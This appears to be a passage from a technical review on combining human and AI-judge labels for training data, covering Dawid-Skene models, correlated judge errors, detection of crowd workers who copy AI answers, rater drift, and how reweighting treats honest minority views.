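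| Model | Matching products | Tweets | Document relevance | Adult websites | Mean of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.66 | 93.31 | 54.19 | 36.04 | 81.96 |
| Dawid-Skene | 93.66 | 96.00 | 61.30 | 36.05 | 83.09 |
| GLAD | 92.20 | 95.20 | 53.59 | 36.47 | 83.05 |
| BCC | 93.78 | 96.00 | 60.72 | 36.34 | 83.52 |
| CBCC | 93.72 | 96.00 | 56.05 | 36.28 | 82.91 |

After four decades, the original Dawid-Skene model still performs about as well as BCC and GLAD. BCC beats it by less than half a point on average, and GLAD is slightly worse and far slower. On the document data, GLAD took over an hour and a half, compared with 11 seconds for Dawid-Skene.

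The gain over majority voting is also modest, averaging about one percentage point. Li and colleagues tested nine earlier alternatives to majority voting, and only GLAD beat it at the 5% significance level. Majority voting does well when each item has at least five votes and most raters are good. It also came close to HybridConfusion on the search ratings, where the raters were rigorously trained and knew someone was checking their work.

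Some of the differences behind these averages are large, though. In the product data, raters decided whether two listings described the same product, and only about 12% of the pairs matched, so always answering "different" would be right 88% of the time. The F1 score is more informative here because it combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches found. It rises from 59% with majority voting to 72% with Dawid-Skene. Raters were much better at recognizing different products than matching ones, because one visible difference is enough to tell two products apart, while confirming a match means checking every detail. A confusion matrix, unlike a single accuracy figure, can represent this difference in skill.

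On the adult websites, no model was much better than a simple majority vote, and accuracy stopped improving after about five votes per site. This could happen if many raters made the same mistakes, because extra votes would then repeat them.

The Dawid-Skene model had even less of an advantage in a comparison using AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families to judge 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Dawid-Skene did worse than majority voting on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%), better on another (89.5% against 88.7%) and practically the same on the other two. Kohli attributes the worse result to the judges' strongly correlated errors, which can cause EM to estimate their accuracy incorrectly.

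### Shared errors

Suppose five raters, each right 70% of the time, judge one response. Three say "harmful" and two say "safe". If they judged independently, each vote has a weight of 0.85, the total is +0.85, and the probability of "harmful" is 70%. If two of the raters who said "harmful" copied the third, there is only one independent vote for "harmful" against two for "safe", so the correct total is −0.85, the probability of "harmful" is 30%, and the label changes to "safe".

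Estimating reliability from the votes makes the problem worse. If the three raters always give identical answers, the Dawid-Skene model estimates that they never err, as with B and C in the last section, and they decide every item. The labels are then 70% correct, but the model's confidence in them is 100%. Dropping the two copies would raise accuracy to 78%, and a majority of five independent raters would be right 84% of the time.

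AI judges don't need to copy each other to cause this problem, because similar training can give them the same blind spots. Researchers often summarize the effect with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Every vote counts in full if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but n judges count as only one if they always err together (ρ = 1). The formula comes from the variance of an average, because averaging n correlated errors reduces the variance only as much as averaging this smaller number of independent ones.

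Two 2026 studies besides Kohli's applied the formula to AI judges. *SynthAVE* used 21 judge configurations, many of them the same models with different prompts, to check labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on preference comparisons that had trusted answers.

| Judges | Source | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
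| 9 models from 7 families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 configurations | *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |

High accuracy doesn't make judges' errors independent. The last three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

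Even when all nine judges in Kohli's main dataset agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, that rate would be about 0.02%. The dataset treats the majority view of 100 people as the true answer, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous items. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole effect, because on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

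Choosing judges from different companies does not always make their errors much less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Kohli found a much smaller gap (about 0.44 against 0.39), and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing strong and weak models. Adding five open-weight judges, which made different mistakes, to six frontier judges raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open-weight judges also made many more mistakes, and the mixed panel's majority was right less often (91.5%) than the majority of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone (93.3%).

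### Correcting for shared errors

The formula for effective votes measures the problem but doesn't identify whose votes the developer should discount. In the example with two copies, the average correlation is 0.3 and the formula gives 2.3 effective votes, although three raters judged independently. The result is below three because the formula applies to an equal average of all five votes.

Hossain and colleagues use the separate correlation for each pair of judges. Their CorrFilter method scores the group S that supports an answer as:

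score = |S| / √(sum of all error correlations within S, counting each judge's correlation of 1 with itself)

The three identical raters score 3/√9 = 1, while two independent raters score 2/√2 = 1.41. The method uses this score to decide which majority verdicts to keep for training and leaves the verdicts unchanged. It works best when most judges fail on the same items. If only a small group shares a weakness, the average correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable, and a different filter works better.

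Kohli tried to correct the votes by weighting them according to the correlations between judges. On one dataset, this closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve. On another, it did worse than majority voting.

Both methods need some known answers to measure the errors, and the votes alone can't replace them. For example, two different explanations predict exactly the same votes from the five raters above. In the first, all five are right 70% of the time and two are copying a third. In the second, the three identical raters are always right, and the other two are right only 58% of the time and tend to make the same mistakes.

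The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) has the same limit. When raters err independently, their agreement rates follow a regular pattern, which coordinated raters disturb. The method uses this disturbance to split the raters into two groups. To decide which group to believe, the developer must know that a particular rater is trustworthy or assume that most raters are honest. In the example, assuming an honest majority would favor the copies, who are three of the five raters. The method also needs more than K² honest raters for K possible answers, so at least five for yes-or-no items and 17 for a four-point scale.

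A small set of trusted labels is often the more practical solution. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) had two AI classifiers sort 35,278 code comments by the kind of task a developer had used AI for. The classifiers disagreed on 11,781 comments, about a third. The researchers combined the answers with the Dawid-Skene model, using 400 human-labeled comments to set the model's starting frequencies and confusion matrices.

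Human labels, or something similar, were necessary because two raters are too few to determine the model's parameters, as in the last section. With six task types and a "false positive" option, the model has 90 unknowns, while the two classifiers' joint answers provide only 48 independent numbers. The human labels steer EM toward one of the many solutions that fit. They are also the only evidence about comments on which both classifiers made the same mistake.

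On another 100 human-labeled comments, the combined labels agreed fairly well with people (0.70 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect). But 400 labels may still have been too few. "Code enhancement" made up about 5% of the human-labeled tasks and 16% of the final dataset. The human-labeled comments were a random sample from the same collection, so chance is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. The classifiers probably overused the category, and the anchor contained only about 16 examples of it to correct them.

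### Same votes, different labels

Suppose D says a response is safe, two experienced raters who are each right 80% of the time say it is harmful, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The two "harmful" votes multiply the odds of "harmful" by 4 × 4 = 16. Under the Dawid-Skene model, D's vote rules out "harmful", so the stored label is "safe". Under HybridConfusion, D's vote only divides the odds by 8, which leaves odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% probability, in favor of "harmful", so that becomes the label.

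A developer who switches between two defensible models will change old labels without learning anything new about the raters. In Zheng and colleagues' document data, a model with one accuracy per rater was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 61.3% for Dawid-Skene. The two must therefore disagree on at least 13% of the documents with known answers, or about 580 out of 4,460. A model's starting point can also change the labels. When Zheng and colleagues started the single-accuracy model from simulated test scores for each rater, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 55.2% on the same votes.

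A developer can separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new votes by first running the new model on the old votes. Label changes in that run come from the model, and further changes after adding the new votes reflect new evidence about the raters. Labels that stay the same under several models are usually safer to keep, but this agreement is weaker evidence if all the models assume independent errors, because copied votes will bias them all in the same way.

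## Why estimates change and how far back a revision should reach

A developer estimates that a rater is right 90% of the time, but the rater gets only 14 of the latest 20 test items right. A rater who was right 90% of the time would score 14 or lower on about one in 90 such tests, so the developer lowers the estimate. The Dawid-Skene model gives each rater a single confusion matrix that doesn't change over time, so the lower estimate would apply to every judgment the rater has made. Whether it should apply to the older judgments depends on why the rater scored low.

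The rater may have been this unreliable all along, and the earlier estimate may have been too high by chance. In that case, every judgment the rater has made, back to the first, is in doubt. So are the estimates for other raters whose accuracy the developer inferred partly from their agreement with this one.

An estimate may also change because the rater has changed. Bonald and Combes (2018), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, point out that raters improve with practice and that their knowledge can go out of date. The judgments in doubt are only those made after a decline, before an improvement, or during a temporary lapse.

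A rater's estimated reliability can also change because the standard changed, even if the rater did not. Suppose the developer rewrites its instructions so that the correct answer reverses on one item in ten, and then rescores old judgments against the new answers. A rater who was right 90% of the time is now right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The rewrite casts doubt on every rater's earlier judgments, but only on the items whose answer reversed. This rater's old answers are now wrong 90% of the time on those items and still right 90% of the time on the rest. Lowering the rater's weight on all items, from 2.20 to 1.52, would weaken the good answers without correcting the bad ones.

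A new standard lowers most raters' scores on the same date, which helps distinguish it from one rater's fatigue, but a harder batch of items can also lower most raters' scores at once. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that tells cats from dogs by looking for a tail. Its accuracy changes when tailless bulldogs become more common, even though the program stays the same. The paper's method tracks accuracy without identifying why it changed. That is enough for labeling the next item, but a developer deciding which old labels to revisit also needs to know the cause.

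### Evidence that prompts a revision

Items with known answers are the most direct evidence, but they are usually few, and a total score can hide a change. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time in the first half of a session and guesses in the second. With five test items in each half and a pass mark of eight out of ten, this rater still passes 36% of the time.

Test items can still work when raters are able to paste them into a chatbot. In a survey from July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) asked a comprehension question that current chatbots answered correctly. Only 67.4% of the participants they suspected of using AI got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. They guess that these people let AI write the longer answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly.

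Developers can also show a rater the same item twice. If mistakes are independent, a rater who is right 90% of the time gives the same answer 82% of the time, and a guesser does so 50% of the time. Repeats are easy to run because nobody has to know the true answer, but they don't reveal consistent mistakes. For example, a rater who always picks the longer response gives the same answer both times. In preference data, an inconsistent answer may also just mean that the choice was close.

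An audit looks at how the rater worked. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting, and flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in outside text of at least ten words, or who pasted something for every open question. They also counted anyone who admitted to using AI. Such audits can show why and when a rater's reliability changed, which a test score rarely does. But the flags can be wrong. Two reviewers who read the answers disagreed with the flags on 17 of 199 participants, and nobody could establish who was right. Developers who set raters' weights to zero because of such flags should expect to restore some of those weights later.

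### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores how informative a rater's answers are about other raters' answers, without using any known answers. In a simple version, the score for two raters is:

score = P(they agree on the same item) − P(they agree when each judges a different item)

The second term removes agreement that raters can reach without reading the items. Someone who always clicks the left response, or who guesses, scores zero because they agree with a colleague as often on different items as on the same one. If both answers are equally common, the second term is one half, and the score is half of the surplus used in the Dawid-Skene calculations.

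Two raters who copy the same AI model defeat this scheme. They agree on every item and score 0.5, the maximum, while two honest raters who are each right 90% of the time score 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. To correct for this, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer have an AI model label the items too, and then compare raters only across items to which the AI gave the same label.

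On the items where the AI picked the left response, the copiers always picked left too. They therefore agree as often on different items as on the same one, and their score falls to zero. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the two honest raters still agree on 82% of the shared items but on only about 62% of pairs of different items. Their score is 0.20, which reflects what they noticed that the AI missed.

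The study tested this on 3,459 social media comments that people had rated for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and on 10,461 preference comparisons, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. Nobody knew which of the real raters had cheated, so the researchers simulated cheaters. They replaced up to 20% of the raters with simulated raters who copied GPT-4's answers, up to 20% with ones who answered at random, and up to 20% with ones who nearly always gave the most common answer. They ran the simulation 50 times for each share of GPT-4 copiers.

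The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Dawid-Skene | Peer prediction | Peer prediction with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The correction matters most for preference comparisons, the kind of data that reward models use. In the worst tenth of those trials, Dawid-Skene scored 0.41 or less, which means it tended to rank cheaters above honest raters. The corrected score stayed above 0.77 in nine trials out of ten. Dawid-Skene often did better when none of the cheaters used AI. The developer doesn't need AI labels for every item, since labeling half was usually enough to beat ordinary peer prediction.

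These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the simulated cheaters copied the AI on every item and real people may copy only some of the time. Honest work still earns a higher score on average than occasional copying, as long as honest answers have more in common, beyond what the AI labels explain, than copied answers do. This generally held in the tests when the developer used the same AI model as the cheaters. Raters who form their own view and then blend it with the AI's answer are harder to guard against. The guarantee holds for them only if the developer's AI labels account for nearly everything that the copied answers have in common with each other and with the truth, and in the tests they didn't. The method also depends on people noticing things that AI models miss. GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models in the study, and as models' labels come closer to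 those of careful people, honest raters' scores will shrink toward zero too.

### How often raters use AI

In the best-known estimate, from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues found that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used AI to summarize text. A follow-up run a few weeks later, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), found that about a third of workers did so on Prolific, a platform for research studies. The researchers chose summarizing because it is tedious for people and easy for AI, so neither figure is strong evidence about other tasks.

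Later estimates vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin gave the same survey to about 50 people each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of these apparently separate raters may have been working together.

The best current evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 submissions they made on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of these users had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it, and the rate didn't rise over time. The 1% figure may be somewhat low because it leaves out other chatbots, or somewhat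 high because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT every week.

The 5% of workers who used AI most accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate of AI use would fall to 0.4%. A developer who discovers AI use in its data therefore has little reason to discount every rater's judgments. Giving each rater a single reliability figure doesn't solve the problem either, because most workers used AI only occasionally. Only 13.5% of them used it on 2% or more of their submissions, and 40% of the assisted submissions contained only one exchange with ChatGPT.

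Quality checks are unlikely to catch AI-assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, and Prolific's AI detector covers only open questions. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where the instructions clearly prohibited AI.

AI help may make a rater more accurate, but raters who use the same model share its mistakes, so combining their votes adds less information.

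Researchers don't agree on what to do with answers they believe AI wrote. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had seen such answers. Of those 44, about 57% excluded them, 27% kept them with a warning label, 25% set them aside for separate analysis and 14% kept them unchanged. Some did more than one of these.

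### The Scale AI case

A whole project can also come under suspicion. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a 2025 report in the magazine Inc. on internal documents from Scale AI, a company that hires contractors to produce training data. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded a project for Google with spam, which the documents defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes." The project was supposed to employ experts, but a former manager told Inc. that nobody checked their degrees. The manager also said that the company had once assigned 800 spammers to a single team.

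Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. If this is right, Google has nothing to revise. If some spam got through, Google would need to know which contractor produced each item, or else doubt more than a year of work. Even those records might not be enough, because a reliability estimate is tied to an account, and a spammer can start again with a new one. Some spammers reportedly came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location, after Scale had caught them.

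### Raters who change partway through

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for changes in rater accuracy in CIFAR-10H, a collection in which 2,571 people each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories such as cat, truck and ship. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first. Other raters stayed accurate on the same pictures, so the pictures didn't cause the drop.

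Nine of the 18 passed the project's ten attention checks. Rater 1004 got nine of the ten right despite a mid-session lapse, when accuracy fell to about 15% and then recovered. Rater 454 was almost perfect for about 120 pictures, and then accuracy collapsed. A few of the others answered nearly at random for most of the session, so they belong with the raters who were unreliable all along.

Large drops like these affected fewer than 1% of raters, but the sessions were short and the task was easy. Harder work may produce bigger changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

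Suppose a rater is 90% accurate for 1,000 judgments and 50% accurate for the next 1,000. The lifetime estimate is 70%, which was never the rater's actual accuracy. Using it gives every stored vote a weight of 0.85, when the first 1,000 should have a weight of 2.20 and the rest zero.

Suppose two colleagues, each right 70% of the time, judge the same items. In the first thousand, the rater disagrees with the colleagues' shared answer on about 130 items and is right on 81 of them. A weight of 2.20 for the rater exceeds the colleagues' combined 1.69, so the rater's answer should be chosen. The lifetime weight is too low for that, and using it leaves 32 more items with wrong labels.

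In the second thousand, the colleagues disagree with each other on about 420 items, and the rater's guess decides the label. No weighting could get more than half of these labels right, because there is no useful evidence to break the tie. But the lifetime estimate gives each of them a 70% probability of being correct, when the true probability is 50%. Anyone using these estimates to choose which labels to recheck would overlook them.

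If the rater had judged alone, the lifetime estimate would imply 300 errors in each thousand, but the actual numbers would be about 100 in the first thousand and 500 in the second.

### Sliding windows and streaming estimates

The simplest way to follow a changing rater is a sliding window, which uses only the most recent judgments. Suppose the developer could check every answer, and the rater in the example started guessing 300 judgments ago. A window of 100 gives an accuracy estimate of about 50%, give or take five points. A window of 1,000 gives 78%, give or take one. The longer window's estimate is more precise, but it averages the rater's accuracy from before and after the change.

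The best window length depends on how fast raters change, which the developer usually doesn't know. Mazzetto and colleagues' method chooses the length from the votes by comparing how often raters agree in windows of different lengths. If the agreement rate in a longer window differs from the rate in a shorter one by more than chance can explain, the raters have probably changed, so the method uses the shorter window. While the raters stay the same, the window can keep growing.

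Streaming estimates do something similar without a sharp cutoff. After each judgment:

new estimate = (1 − β) × old estimate + β × latest result

The latest result is 1 if the rater was right and 0 if not, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast older results lose weight. With β = 0.01, the estimate for the rater in the example is still about 65% a hundred judgments after the change. With β = 0.03, it has reached 52%, but it fluctuates by about six points, compared with three and a half at β = 0.01. Bonald and Combes proved that the noise grows with √β and the delay with 1/β, so reducing one increases the other. Their version doesn't need known answers, because it averages how often a rater agrees with the others.

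The algorithm labels each item as the votes come in and doesn't have to store them. This saves memory, but it also freezes each label as soon as it is made.

### Filtering and smoothing

Windows and streaming estimates are both forms of filtering, which estimates a rater's reliability at a given time from the data up to that time. Smoothing also uses later data. Dynamic Bayesian models, which treat the rater's condition as a hidden variable that can change between judgments, can either filter or smooth.

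Suppose a rater is either careful, and right 90% of the time, or guessing. The developer is sure the rater has been careful so far. Before each new test item, a careful rater has a 5% chance of starting to guess, and for simplicity a rater who starts guessing never stops. The rater gets the next four test items wrong, right, wrong and wrong.

| Test item | Result | P(guessing), filtering | P(guessing), smoothing |
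|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 21% | 55% |
| 2 | right | 15% | 66% |
| 3 | wrong | 55% | 84% |
| 4 | wrong | 87% | 87% |

Suppose the rater gets the first item wrong. Under filtering, the prior probability that the rater is guessing is 0.05, and a guesser is wrong half the time, which gives 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The prior probability that the rater is careful is 0.95, and a careful rater is wrong 10% of the time, which gives 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The probability that the rater was guessing is therefore 0.025/0.120, or about 21%, so the mistake more likely came from a careful rater.

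Smoothing uses all four results to compare every possible starting date. The probability that the rater was already guessing at item 1 and produced these four results is 0.05 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.0031. Adding up the corresponding products for all possible dates, including never, gives about 0.0057. Dividing the first number by the second gives a 55% probability that the rater was guessing at item 1. The two methods agree at the last item because no later data exist yet.

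The difference changes the weight of stored judgments. For an ordinary vote cast around item 1, filtering estimates the rater's accuracy at 82%, which gives the vote a weight of 1.49. Smoothing lowers the estimate to 68% and halves the weight to 0.75. The vote has not changed, and all the new evidence comes from later work.

Filtering is the right choice when somebody has to act immediately, before the rater's later answers exist. Mou and colleagues studied systems in this position, which decide for each picture whether to answer themselves or ask a person. In simulations based on rater 454's accuracy, a system that allowed for changes in reliability was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for one that assumed fixed reliability. But a developer revising an archive already has the later answers, and ignoring them wastes evidence.

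Some models fit a rater's whole history at once, which has the same effect as smoothing. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (Tu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) models an ordinary rater's attention as rising at first and then declining as the rater completes more tasks. A mistake late in the session can change the estimated curve, and so the weight of earlier answers. The assumed shape helps when data are scarce, but it would be a poor fit for rater 1004, whose attention disappeared and came back.

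Smoothing works only if the developer kept the individual votes and recorded when each was made. Even then, it may not date a change exactly. In the example, further test items could make it practically certain that the rater is guessing now, but the probability for item 1 would level off at about 63%. Later mistakes show that the rater changed but eventually add no information about when. Dating the change more precisely requires more evidence from around that time, such as other raters' answers to the items the rater judged then.

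## When disagreement is error and when it is a difference of values

The methods described so far assume that every item has one true answer, so they count each departure from it as a mistake. But raters can get the same low reliability score for different reasons, and not all of them are mistakes. Suppose four raters judge whether responses are harmful, and each matches the estimated true answers 70% of the time. The first reads only 40% of the responses and guesses on the rest. The second reads them all but doesn't know enough chemistry to recognize dangerous advice. The third thinks that "harmful" means "rude". The fourth understands the task and the responses but believes that adults should be free to ask about risky things.

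With a single accuracy estimate per rater, all four get a weight of 0.85. A full confusion matrix would show that the permissive rater leans toward "safe", but the chemistry novice leans the same way. The developer would want to drop the guesses, discount the novice only on chemistry, and set aside the answers about rudeness. How to treat the permissive rater depends on what the judgments are for.

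Raters often read a question differently even when the task seems to be purely about language. In natural language inference, raters decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) used raters' explanations to show that raters often disagree because they are answering different questions about the same text. In about 13% of the data, raters gave the same label but understood the text differently. According to *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), these raters could choose several labels at once but chose only one in 83% of their responses, so they were mostly not wavering.

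### How reweighting shrinks a careful minority

Suppose 100 raters judge 1,000 items as harmful or safe, and nobody makes a mistake. Eighty of them share the same views, and the other 20 disagree with them on 300 items. If the developer treats the majority's answers as true, each rater in the minority is counted as right on 700 items and scores 0.7, the same as a rater who guesses on 60% of the items and matches the majority on the rest.

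The developer now reweights the votes, giving the minority's votes a weight of 0.85. The majority's perfect scores would give infinite weights, so the developer caps those scores at 0.95, which gives a weight of 2.94. Reweighting changes nothing on the 700 undisputed items, where everyone gives the same answer, so the lower weight matters only where the minority disagrees.

Suppose five randomly chosen raters judge each item. Among 300 disputed items, about 17 (5.8%) get at least three raters from the minority, so a simple majority vote produces the minority's answer on those items. After reweighting, three minority votes total 2.54 and two majority votes total 5.89, so the minority's answer wins only if at least four of the five raters belong to the minority, which happens on about two items. The other 15 labels flip, although every rater voted carefully and honestly.

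In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated the same 80/20 split with 150 raters, 500 items and five votes per item. As they increased the share of disputed items, Dawid-Skene, majority voting and three other models became steadily worse at recovering the minority's true answers, while remaining accurate for the majority. For MACE, a Bayesian relative of Dawid-Skene, the correlation between raters' estimated and actual competence was also only 0.58, so a developer could easily mistake good raters for bad ones.

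Their own model, NUTMEG, gives each item a separate true answer for each group of raters. Each rater has their own probability of answering out of habit, regardless of the item, and otherwise gives their group's answer. Careful minority members match their own group, so they keep a high score, and the correlation between scores and actual competence rises to 0.81.

This approach requires knowing each rater's group and having enough votes from each group. With five random raters per item, about a third of the items get no vote from a 20% minority (0.8⁵ = 0.33). In another simulation, five votes per item were enough to recover the answers of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy, but a 10% minority would have needed more than 15.

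### What the judgments are for

When two answers to the same item are both defensible, a developer still has to choose which one to train on. Coyne argues that the choice depends on the raters' role. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their decision counts because of who they are, as a legislature's does.

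Coyne discusses how to choose, instruct and check raters, but not how to revise stored labels. The last column of the table is an inference from the other columns.

| Role | Coyne's example | Coyne on checking raters | Implication for a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Compare raters with the designers, who may overrule them | Correct any label the designers now reject |
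| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | Agreement between raters is a suitable check | Weight votes by reliability |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | Avoid checks based on agreement or on the designers' answers | Discount careless votes but not unusual ones |
| Authority | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Avoid the same checks | Don't discount votes for dissent |

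If the 300 disputed items in the example are about dosages, the two groups can't both be right, and the developer should trust the more reliable one. As with copied votes, the developer needs outside evidence, such as a pharmacist's answers, to tell which group that is.

If the items are about what a community finds offensive, the record for a disputed item should show that 20% of people dissent. The new weights reduce the minority's share of the total to about 7%, which makes an accurate record inaccurate.

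Authority doesn't entitle the minority to win. Coyne regards majority rule as the default way to settle such disputes, and under it the 20 would lose most votes. Reweighting makes their votes count for less, so they also lose the 15 items they would have won under majority rule. A developer could still void a vote from someone who never read the response, or who pasted in a chatbot's answer, because that person didn't make a decision. Coyne also requires a decision about harm to reflect a reasonable view of harm, which would exclude the rater who thinks harm means rudeness.

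Few rater pools have this kind of authority, though. Coyne says that the raters must be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developer probably has to consent to being bound by them. A contractor who disagrees with colleagues doesn't gain this authority just because the question is political. For most existing preference data, raters can realistically be treated only as extending the designers' judgment or as providing evidence.

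As Coyne reports, the InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cutoff when selecting raters. If they shared the majority's views, all 20 minority members would fall below it. Such a cutoff is reasonable when raters are supposed to stand in for the designers. Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and didn't filter them by agreement. Using the same cutoff to revise Anthropic's data would hold the raters to a standard they were never asked to meet.

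A single stored preference can also mix several roles. A rater may prefer one medical answer to another because of its dosage, which is a matter of fact, or its tone, which is for the designers to decide. Coyne recommends collecting such judgments separately. If the developer asked only for an overall preference, a later revision has to apply the same rule to the judgments of dosage and tone.

### What happened when researchers removed inconsistent raters

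Ghafouri and colleagues question whether many stored judgments express any preference at all. They analyzed two datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI models' replies in conversations. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to use their own values to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful).

Ghafouri and colleagues first compared the scores that one person gave to very similar items, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PluriHarms, 36% of these pairs were inconsistent. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, but the figure was 55% in a robustness check that used the same similarity cutoff on 43,933 pairs, so the PRISM result depends heavily on which pairs are chosen.

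The best evidence of error is a set of 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points differently. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, answers from people with no real preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences made up on the spot, four to confusion about the task, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations. The researchers also selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

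The evidence from PluriHarms is less clear, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. The researchers picked three pairs of prompts that seemed to make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other. But raters may have noticed a real difference between the reactor prompts, because on average they scored one 15 points higher than the other, while the averages for the other two pairs were almost equal.

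The best-known result uses another measure. Three AI models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores, picked at random

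A ratio near 1 means the scores within a theme vary as much as a random selection of scores would. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, separately from all raters, the consistent half and the inconsistent half. For each draw, they took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with a score of 50 as the threshold.

The 18.6% of flipped verdicts mentioned earlier comes from the paper's summary, which also reports that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts the mean rating by 13.2 points. The appendix suggests smaller effects. When only the consistent half of the raters voted, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) differed from the full pool's, and when only the inconsistent half voted, 11 did. The 18.6% seems to add these two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. The 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves,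 so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

Whether these flips corrected errors depends on what the ratio measures. Suppose two raters score five privacy prompts and five weapons prompts, and each set ranges from harmless to dangerous. The first rater scores by topic alone, giving every privacy prompt 30 and every weapons prompt 80. The second reads each prompt and gives the five in each set 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first rater's ratio is 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. The second rater's is slightly above 1, so a filter based on this ratio would remove the better rater.

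In PluriHarms, raters could plausibly have scored prompts by topic. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from benign to unambiguously harmful, and selected 150 prompts across that range, so prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. Raters who go by topic would give high scores even to harmless questions about alarming subjects, which would fit the finding that raters with low ratios judged content to be more harmful overall (the correlation was −0.65). Carelessness could produce the same pattern. Random scores average about 50, so careless raters would have higher means than careful raters if careful raters usually scored below 50.

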